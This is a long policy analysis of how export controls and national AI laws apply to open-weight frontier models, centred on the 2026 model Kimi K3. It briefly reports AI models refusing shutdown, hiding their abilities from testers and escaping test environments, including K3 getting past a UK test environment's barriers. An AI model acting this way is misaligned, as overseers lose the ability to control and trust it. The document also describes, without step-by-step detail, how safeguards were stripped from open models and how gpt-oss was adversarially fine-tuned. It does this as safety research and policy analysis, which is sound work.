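Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of the House that month (Common Dreams, *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so a new version is plausible, but its limits on state law could change.

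## Export controls and sanctions on model weights

Export law controls the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. It can require a company to get a licence before sending a model's weights abroad, but it usually does not cover published information, including weights that anyone can download. The United States currently has no general export control on weights. In October 2026 China proposed one that could apply to future open releases, including a successor to Kimi K3.

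### The American control on closed weights

The Biden administration created the first American control on weights in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department rule mostly about advanced chips, added a classification for weights called 4E091. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Exporters would have needed a licence to send those weights to any country, although an exception covered companies based in certain low-risk places, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology.

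The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or programming interface. A bank in Brazil could have kept paying to use a controlled model, but nobody could have sent the bank its weights without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security was worried about theft, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly.

The control did not apply to published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also did not apply to closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since people would have little reason to steal one when they could download a better model. As the best open-weight model improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt. Models fine-tuned from published weights were also exempt, unless the extra training was very large.

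An American company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept the weights secret would have needed a licence to put a copy in a Brazilian data centre, and would almost certainly not have got one for China. If it had instead posted the weights on a public website, it would not have needed a licence, even though people in both countries could have downloaded them. The weights would have been just as useful to an attacker and much easier to get. Posting them could also have freed competitors' less capable closed models from control.

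Exempting copies that are already public from licensing makes sense, because a licence cannot make them secret again. But a licence requirement could still prevent the first publication of a model's weights. Such a requirement would probably face a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, so 4E091 never had any practical effect on open or closed models. Kimi K3 would have been outside it anyway, because its weights are public and its training compute is probably well below 10^26 FLOP. Its restrictive licence would probably not have changed this, because the test in American export law is whether people can pass the information on freely, and the licence lets them redistribute the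 file. In the EU, however, the licence's terms for large hosts probably disqualify K3 as open source.

### The order against Anthropic

The government has not replaced 4E091 with another general rule, but it has used export law to restrict individual models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those it employs. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards, and that the government said this technique gave users abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic called the technique simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers.

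The department lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*). The Indian Express article describes the order as the first major use of export law directly against AI models.

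This order went further than 4E091, which would have let foreigners keep using the models on Anthropic's servers. It was also closer to a safety rule, because it responded to what people could do with a model once its safeguards had failed. But it worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off, and an open-weight developer cannot do that to copies other people are running. It is unclear whether the department could use such an order to stop a developer from publishing weights, given the exclusion for published information and the likely constitutional challenge.

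### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot opened K3 to customers, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using restricted American technology to build it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, and that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and used more of them in Thailand. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale without detection, according to Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*.

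Buying restricted chips can violate export law, while distillation mainly violates the terms on which a company sells access to its model. Both allegations are hard for outsiders to check. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models. Anthropic had disabled Fable from mid-June until 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch, so Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers before the shutdown or work very quickly after it ended.

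Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). The company published the weights on 27 July as planned, and developers in the United States could download them like anyone else.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies that illegally copied American AI could be sanctioned or put on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Singh also reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security was investigating whether Chinese companies had gained access to restricted chips through unofficial channels. Bessent's threat came while Moonshot was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. The company expected to raise a final round of funding first, at a reported valuation of about $50 billion.

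The government had apparently not carried out its threat against Moonshot by early December. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and the cloud company Megaspeed. Moonshot was not among the seven named in Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The previous additions were in October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so Moonshot was not listed between K3's launch and November. The Treasury also appears not to have sanctioned the company.

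The November listings were also about chips. The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, and did not need to show that any model was dangerous. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips.

### What penalties would do to K3

Placing Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to train its next model. How much harder would depend on how well Moonshot could manage without American chips. Alibaba and Huawei have already adapted some of their systems to run K3, but running a finished model is much easier than training a new one. The listing would not affect K3's weights, because the list restricts what Americans sell to a company and does not stop them from downloading its files.

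Treasury sanctions could be more disruptive. The strictest kind generally forbids Americans to do business with the target or pay it. Such sanctions on K3's developer could prevent American cloud companies from making the separate agreement that the model's licence requires of large hosts. A small company that runs its own copy needs no such agreement and might be able to continue using the model. A more permissive licence would make a model less vulnerable to sanctions, because its users would have less reason to deal with the developer.

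Penalties for how a company made a model do not depend on how dangerous the model is. A company could be sanctioned for using smuggled chips to train a harmless translation model. Another could use lawfully purchased chips and its own data to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and publish the weights without breaking any of the rules that Kratsios said Moonshot had broken. American officials describe distillation as a security threat because it may help China develop dangerous models sooner, but punishing distillation would not require anyone to test whether K3 is dangerous, and showing that it is safe would not be a defence.

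The penalties could still reduce risk indirectly by delaying the next strong open model. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's objection that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their defences instead. This objection is persuasive for K3, which is already public, but less so for future models, because training them requires many physical chips, which customs officers can stop.

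### China's proposed export control

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). For large models, the draft would require a licence to export weights, source code, important training checkpoints and unpublished methods for training or running the model efficiently. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a detailed reading of the Chinese text, says that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

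| Test in the draft | Would Kimi K3 meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Probably not; the largest Chinese training runs are estimated at about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Yes, it has 2.8 trillion |
| In the global top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Probably; it ranked fourth on one index of overall performance |

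The Straits Times describes the control more narrowly, as applying to large or highly ranked models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. ChinaTalk is probably right that the tests are separate. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists models trained on important data separately from models that meet the technical thresholds.

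The size test counts all of a model's weights, so it covers sparse models like K3, which use little training compute for their size. ChinaTalk considers total weights a better measure of the leading Chinese models than compute, but warns that developers could avoid the test by designing models with just under 2 trillion weights. The top-ten test would be harder to avoid, but it is vague because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. It could also apply to a weak model that many people use.

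The draft would affect open releases less than these tests suggest. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the control would not cover technology that is already public. K3's published weights would therefore stay free to download. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source projects, so a developer could go ahead once it had registered. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

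Even an automatic licence would give the Chinese government a power over open weights that 4E091 did not give the American government. A developer of a covered model would have to register before publishing it, so officials would learn of the release while they could still stop it. Officials could also later stop granting licences automatically. Thorbecke concludes in the opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing does not intend to cut off open models now but is making clear that it can.

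A temporary registration requirement took effect the day the ministries published the draft. It applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses the listed technology abroad, or when a foreign company takes control of it. It is unclear whether posting weights on a public website counts. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. An open licence also grants rights to foreign users, so a cautious developer would register before publishing. Moonshot might also need to register its deals with American hosts if it gave them unpublished software for running K3 efficiently.

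The commerce ministry says the controls are for safety. Its spokesperson cited AI that can write and modify malicious code by itself, and the danger of terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining it. ChinaTalk classes the controls on large models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The registration form partly supports that view, since the items ChinaTalk describes cover the recipient, the intended use and the level of secrecy, but not safety test results. Under an automatic licence, officials would therefore learn that a model was being released, but not much about how dangerous it was.

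Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Developers have a reason to publish large models before they do, because weights that are already public would be exempt. If the draft takes effect unchanged, Moonshot will have to register any successor to K3 of the same size before publishing its weights. China could enforce this far more easily than a foreign government could, because Moonshot is based there.

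## Domestic rules in China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China's proposed export control would require developers to obtain a licence before publishing the weights of their largest models, but its domestic rules have no similar requirement. Those rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public, and the official advice on open models is voluntary. South Korea has binding safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. Japan relies mainly on cooperation, and the United Kingdom tests models but has no power to stop their release.

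### China's rules for public AI services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which its cyberspace regulator and six other authorities issued in July 2023. Under Article 2, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures or other content to the public within China. They therefore cover a public chatbot whether its model is open or closed.

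It is less clear whether the Measures also cover the publication of weights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* raised this question about the April 2023 draft, which did not say whether an open-source model that people could download and install was a "service". The final text is narrower. It excludes research and companies' internal use, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). These exclusions do not quite settle the question, since a public download page falls under neither. The definition of a provider also includes those who offer a service through a programming interface "or other means", a phrase that a regulator could stretch to cover publishing weights. But a file of weights generates no content until someone runs it, so the better reading is that the Measures bind whoever runs the model for the public.

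On that reading, Moonshot must comply when it offers its Kimi chatbot in China, and so must a Chinese cloud company that sells access to K3 to the public. A Chinese bank that runs K3 only for its own staff is exempt, as is a German host with only German customers. Uploading the weights probably creates no duty by itself, whether Moonshot uploads the original or a stranger uploads a copy fine-tuned to answer everything.

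A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set out what to test in 2024, and its requirements became the basis of a national standard the next year. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
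- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets;
- infringement of other people's rights, including privacy;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

At least 90% of the answers that assessors sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse.

None of the five groups measures how well a model can attack a network or help someone make a biological weapon. A model could therefore pass despite being dangerous in either way, or fail because of its answers about Chinese politics. The results also apply to the service Chinese users receive, including any keyword filters around the model. People who download the weights do not get those filters.

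The regulator has considerable power over services. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while it finished the Measures, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The regulator would have the experience to check models before their developers published the weights, but it would need a rule that clearly applied to publication.

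### TC260's guidance on open models

TC260 deals with open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the committee prepared it under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The framework is advisory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the previous version as a technical document of the committee, and a developer that ignores such a document breaks no law.

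The framework can still influence later rules. OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean opinion article, explains that it feeds into national standards, which in turn shape rules for particular industries and then companies' own practices. Some national standards are mandatory, and China is drafting a mandatory one on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The head of Concordia AI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that it would be the first of its kind in the world. A policy issued in May 2026 already calls for developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. An open-weight developer would find it difficult to meet a mandatory standard with the same demands if the standard also applied to agents that other people build on downloaded copies.

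TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) identifies two safety weaknesses of open models: users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. This passage does not rank either type above the other.

Its treatment of catastrophic risk has become more concrete with each version. According to The Standard, the 2024 version said only that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 version describes incidents that have reportedly happened, including models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also warns that AI could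 help attackers build and spread autonomous cyber weapons, but does not link this risk to open weights.

In its statement of principles, TC260 calls for research on shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks, which suggests that it does not think adequate norms exist yet. The principles make promoting innovation the first priority and do not set a capability level above which developers should keep weights private.

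Tse and colleagues report that, for open releases, TC260 advises developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about a model's risks and their own security responsibilities, and state which uses are prohibited. They attribute this advice to the second version but cite the third, so anyone who needs the exact wording should check both. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the second version as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open models. A developer could follow all of this advice by writing a good model card, with warnings that would help careful users but that a criminal could ignore.

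Chinese AI companies appear to have rarely published safety test results voluntarily, at least until recently. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released over several years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of these models, or about 31. Companies may keep results private, so the figure probably understates how much testing takes place, and many of the models may be too weak to need much testing.

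DeepSeek has since gone further than TC260's advice. In the autumn of 2026 it said it might stop publishing the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, unless its analysis documented a margin of safety. It listed cybercrime, chemical or biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Actualno calls the policy a direct result of changing Chinese attitudes, including TC260's new framework, which is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. DeepSeek says its limits rest mainly on expert judgement, and it can change the policy because it wrote it.

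### Chinese courts and the planned AI law

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on how courts should apply existing laws in AI disputes. The guidance creates no duty to test a model before release. When courts divide liability among developers, service providers and users, they should consider how open and closed models differ, including how far their risks can spread and how much control anyone has over them. The full text is in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026).

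Unless a statute says otherwise, the person suing must show that the defendant was at fault. The court considers what precautions the developer took, what was technically possible, and whether the user could foresee and control the harm. If a criminal removed K3's safeguards and used the model in an attack, most of these factors would indicate that the criminal was at fault. Moonshot would have a weaker defence if it had known how easily people could remove the safeguards and had published the weights without a warning.

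The guidance also allows courts to reduce the liability of people who provide free code modules and openly explain their functions and safety risks. It is unclear whether a file of weights is a "code module". If it is, a developer that finds a serious danger in its model could still publish it and reduce its liability by openly warning of the danger. That makes sense for an ordinary software bug, which users can avoid once they know about it, but much less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

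China is planning a broader AI Law. IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the country's economic planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up work on it. At the same briefing, the agency's spokesman cited the trillion-parameter models of DeepSeek and Moonshot as signs of progress. The agency made a similar promise in November, when China still had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). No official draft appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the law will cover open releases.

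One hint comes from a commentary by a social media account of the state broadcaster, which HK01 republished as *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026). Most of it defends Chinese open models against Western criticism, but it also relays a suggestion from unnamed policy researchers that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and that some frontier capabilities should be only partly open. A law along those lines would be a real change but would still leave most releases unaffected, which fits the government's wider message that China is the world's benefactor in open-source AI. Semafor notes that Xi Jinping presented China this way in a speech that coincided with K3's launch.

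### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Many of its duties apply to ten "high-impact" fields, such as healthcare, nuclear power, hiring and lending. The Act also has separate safety duties for the most powerful systems, whatever field they are used in. OhmyNews describes it as a law about where people use AI, based on the duties for high-impact fields, but this description leaves out the safety duties.

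Those duties start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A company whose system exceeds that figure must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act does not require the ministry's approval before release.

These duties still apply to open releases, because the Act does not exempt open-source models. However, the Act regulates AI systems and, unlike EU law, has no separate category for models, so a company that publishes only weights might argue that it has not provided a system. That argument is weak if the company also supplies the software to run the weights, as most do. The Act's definition of an AI business, which includes those who develop AI and provide it to others, also counts against it.

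It is harder to say what a lifecycle assessment should include when other people control most of the copies. The Korean Act does not say whether a developer must test a version with its safeguards removed. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Korean Act, and found that risk assessment rules often prescribe a detailed structure but give too little practical guidance.

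The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. This matters because Koreans use Chinese open-weight models alongside American closed ones, as OhmyNews points out. But a company that defies an order to comply can be fined only up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. K3 is also probably well below the compute threshold.

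### Japan

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, aims mainly to promote AI research and use. Under the law, businesses should make active use of AI and cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give the companies involved advice or guidance. The law sets no compute threshold, requires no safety test before release, and contains no fines.

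Japan's AI law is broad enough to cover a company that publishes weights, but it requires little of that company. The government gives more specific advice in its voluntary guidelines for business, under which developers of advanced AI should assess and reduce risks before release. A Japanese laboratory could publish a model as capable as K3 without testing it and face no penalty under the AI law. Officials could ask for an explanation afterwards, and a company that depends on good relations with the government might well cooperate, but a foreign developer with no business in Japan would have less reason to.

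### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that specifically governs the release of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute has no power to license a model, delay its release or order its withdrawal. The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Once a model's weights are public, the institute can download them without permission.

Kimi K3 shows the value and limits of this work. The institute helped to test the model's hacking skills before its release. In August, after the weights were out, K3 got past the barriers of one of the institute's test environments, according to researchers cited in a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Findings like these can help companies see what to defend against and help other developers decide which tests to run. But even if this result had come before the release, the institute could not have made Moonshot withhold the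 weights.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill that year and thought it would probably resemble parts of the EU AI Act. The government does not appear to have introduced a frontier AI bill as of late 2026. A legal right for the institute to test models before release would help with open weights if it also covered foreign developers, but someone would still need the power to act on a bad result.

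### Scope and openness compared

In these countries, unlike in the EU, a developer's choice of licence has little effect on its duties. The table gives the answers to the first two of the five questions for each country and lists binding rules separately from guidance.

| Country and rule | Legal force | Is the model in scope? | Does openness remove duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Binding | When someone offers it as a service to the public in China | No, but publishing the weights alone probably triggers none |
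| China, TC260 framework | Guidance | Yes, at any size | No; it adds advice for open models |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding, with small fines | Above 10^26 FLOP for the safety duties | No |
| Japan, AI law | Binding, without fines | Yes, in very general terms | No, but there are few duties to remove |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No statutory test | There are no frontier duties to remove |

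## Which safety duties can still be carried out after publication

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to test a model, document it, monitor its use, report serious harm, and correct or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer can finish the testing and documentation before it publishes the weights. After publication, it can monitor and report only what it happens to learn about, and it cannot correct or withdraw copies that other people hold.

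| Duty | What the developer needs | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk assessment | The model | No obstacle, if finished before release |
| Documentation, model report, safety framework | Its own records | No obstacle |
| Monitoring for misuse | Sight of users' requests | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Incident reporting | News of the incident and its cause | Depends on what others tell the developer |
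| Marking AI-generated output | Software that users leave in place | Users can remove it |
| Correcting the model | Control of every running copy | Helps only users who install the new version |
| Suspending users | Control of access | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Withdrawing the model | Control of every copy | Ends the developer's own download and service |

### Testing and documentation

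Releasing a model's weights does not excuse a developer from evaluating the model or writing a model report, but it changes what the evaluation needs to test. The operator of a closed model can test the system its customers will use, with filters and refusals in place, while an open-weight developer has to consider the versions that other people could make. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by how capable a well-resourced group could make it through fine-tuning, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The lower threshold is reasonable because a developer that underestimates a risk can add a filter to a closed model after release, but not to copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

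They also advise developers to repeat the affected tests when changing their release method for a model. The American state laws probably do not require this retesting.

A staged release gives the developer time for those tests. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave a wider group of customers access, and released the weights last. This order lets a developer learn from real use while it can still monitor that use.

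### Monitoring and incident reports

When someone runs a downloaded model, their requests never reach the developer, but the developer can still see indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues mention abuse of similar company-hosted models, altered versions that people publish openly, and warnings shared between companies. Moonshot, for example, sells access to K3 and could assume that whatever criminals attempt on its service they will also attempt on private copies. It could not tell how often people misuse those copies or who they are.

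Incident reporting also depends on somebody connecting the harm to the model. Suppose a criminal uses a private, fine-tuned copy of K3 to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital may find the malicious software, but the software need not show which model wrote it. Even if the police seize the criminal's computer and find the model there, they may not tell Moonshot. Moonshot would then have nothing to report, even if the law required it to report such incidents.

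Marking AI-generated output is also less reliable once a model's weights are public. The developer of a closed model can add a hidden mark before output leaves its servers, but an open-weight developer has to build the marking into the weights or the software around them, where a user can remove it. Researchers have also developed ways to mark the weights, or to infer which base model an altered version came from. A determined person can defeat these techniques too, but Tse and colleagues think they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators after an incident.

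### Corrections and suspensions

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer has no account to suspend. The developer might sue someone who breaks the licence, but would first have to find them.

Corrections to a published model work less well than updates to ordinary software. People usually want security updates for a browser because flaws in it put their own data at risk. If a model's flaw is that it helps with cyberattacks, the people at risk are mostly people other than its users, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version.

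Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models will probably need different safety rules because users can modify them and developers cannot recall them. This is true of duties that rely on the developer's continuing control of the model, but most testing and documentation duties could stay as they are if they apply early enough and require developers to test modified versions.

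### How long built-in safeguards last

Safeguards inside the weights are the only ones that every downloader receives, so whether a developer can meet its duty to reduce risk depends heavily on how well they withstand alteration. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, with requests about biological weapons, malicious software and child exploitation. The altered models answered, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article.

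The journalists removed Llama's safeguards in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Those figures are his own, and a download count does not show how many people used the models or for what. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

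The article does not give the number of requests or assess whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the test shows that the refusals were gone but not how much the models would have helped an attacker. Google did not dispute the weakness, calling it a known technical challenge for all open models, and said it rigorously evaluates its open models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both replies depend on the model being safe enough to publish even without its refusals, which is the right standard for an open release.

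The expensive hardware needed to alter a model as large as K3 offers less protection than it seems to. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which people with no expertise can then download. If the model is too large to run at home, they would also need a host willing to offer the altered version.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success so far. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. In the research that Tse and colleagues review, unlearning often hid the knowledge instead of removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods. Even when the knowledge is gone, a user can sometimes supply it in a prompt. Tse and colleagues also warn that the usual durability tests can make a safeguard look stronger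 than it is. A developer's claim that its safeguards resist tampering therefore deserves little weight unless outsiders have tried hard to break them.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never acquired. The review cites three studies from 2025 in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives, for instance through a web search, and researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

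Experience with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, so the cut had no substantial effect. This does not contradict the other studies, because a model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn most of it. But it suggests that a regulator should ask what a developer's filtering achieved, not merely whether the developer filtered.

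Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, said in the Financial Times article that a model that has never seen dangerous material may fail to recognise when someone is using it for harm. This is a drawback for a hosted model, which could otherwise refuse such a user. It matters less for an open model, because a malicious user can remove the refusals anyway.

Filtering also has to happen before the main training run. A regulator that first learns of a model when it is ready for release could require filtering only by making the developer retrain the model. A duty to evaluate the finished model comes too late to ensure filtering, although a developer might filter to avoid failing the evaluation.

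### The test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI modified the larger of the two versions, which has 117 billion weights, as a capable attacker might. It trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further to improve its performance in biology and cyberattack. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to develop such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

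The test examined whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether the model would be a significant advance on the open models people could already download. In biology, a model at the "High" level gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The model's refusal rate was easy to reduce to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

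The extra training made little difference to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The result is therefore less reassuring about later models, because developers work hard to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

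OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company published the weights. It had asked outside experts to review the method, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The test's designers acknowledge its limits. They used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that had been filtered out. A real attacker might therefore make the model more dangerous than they did, especially years later with better techniques. However, the designers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

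None of the laws in force expressly requires a test like this, although the EU's Code of Practice comes close by calling for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. The test is still a good template for a legal duty because it assesses what people could do with the published weights, and developers can finish it while they can still cancel the release. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the test, though it may lack OpenAI's expertise.

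### A baseline that moves

The comparison with existing open models is the weakest part of the test. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main baseline. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier.

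In a September 2025 opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that such a decision rests on a "moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable tests. They also complain that OpenAI acted without external oversight. That is slightly unfair, since outside experts reviewed the method, but they had no power to stop the release.

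Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a model that scores 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge is already public, and regulators accept increases of up to five points. One company publishes a model that scores 55, a rival cites it to justify 60, and after six releases anyone can download a model that scores 80. Each release stayed within the limit, but nobody decided that a score of 80 was safe. Wallace and colleagues concede this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

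OpenAI's test included an absolute limit, because the High level does not change when a competitor releases a model. The objection therefore applies to only one of the test's two questions. But OpenAI wrote that limit and can revise it. For a legal duty, a regulator would need to set the limit, or at least approve it, and use marginal risk only to decide among models below it. Comparing those models with existing ones still has some value, since blocking a release achieves little if people can already download something equally dangerous.

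### What a recall could achieve

The EU's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled is the clearest legal power over a general-purpose model that is already public. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" these measures, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

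The Act does not explain what it means to recall a model. The definitions of recall and withdrawal in the European Commission's *Article 3* cover only AI systems. Recalling a system means trying to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. Withdrawing one means trying to stop its further supply on the market. Both definitions describe measures "aiming" at a result. If the Commission applied them to models by analogy, a developer could argue that it had complied by taking down its files and asking users to delete their copies, even if few did.

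If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw and recall K3, the simplest step would be to remove Moonshot's own download, which the company could do within minutes. This would make the model somewhat harder to get for people who didn't already have it. Other people's uploads would remain until the repositories hosting them took them down. Repositories could easily find copies under the original name, but they might need techniques for tracing a model's origin to identify fine-tuned or merged versions under new names.

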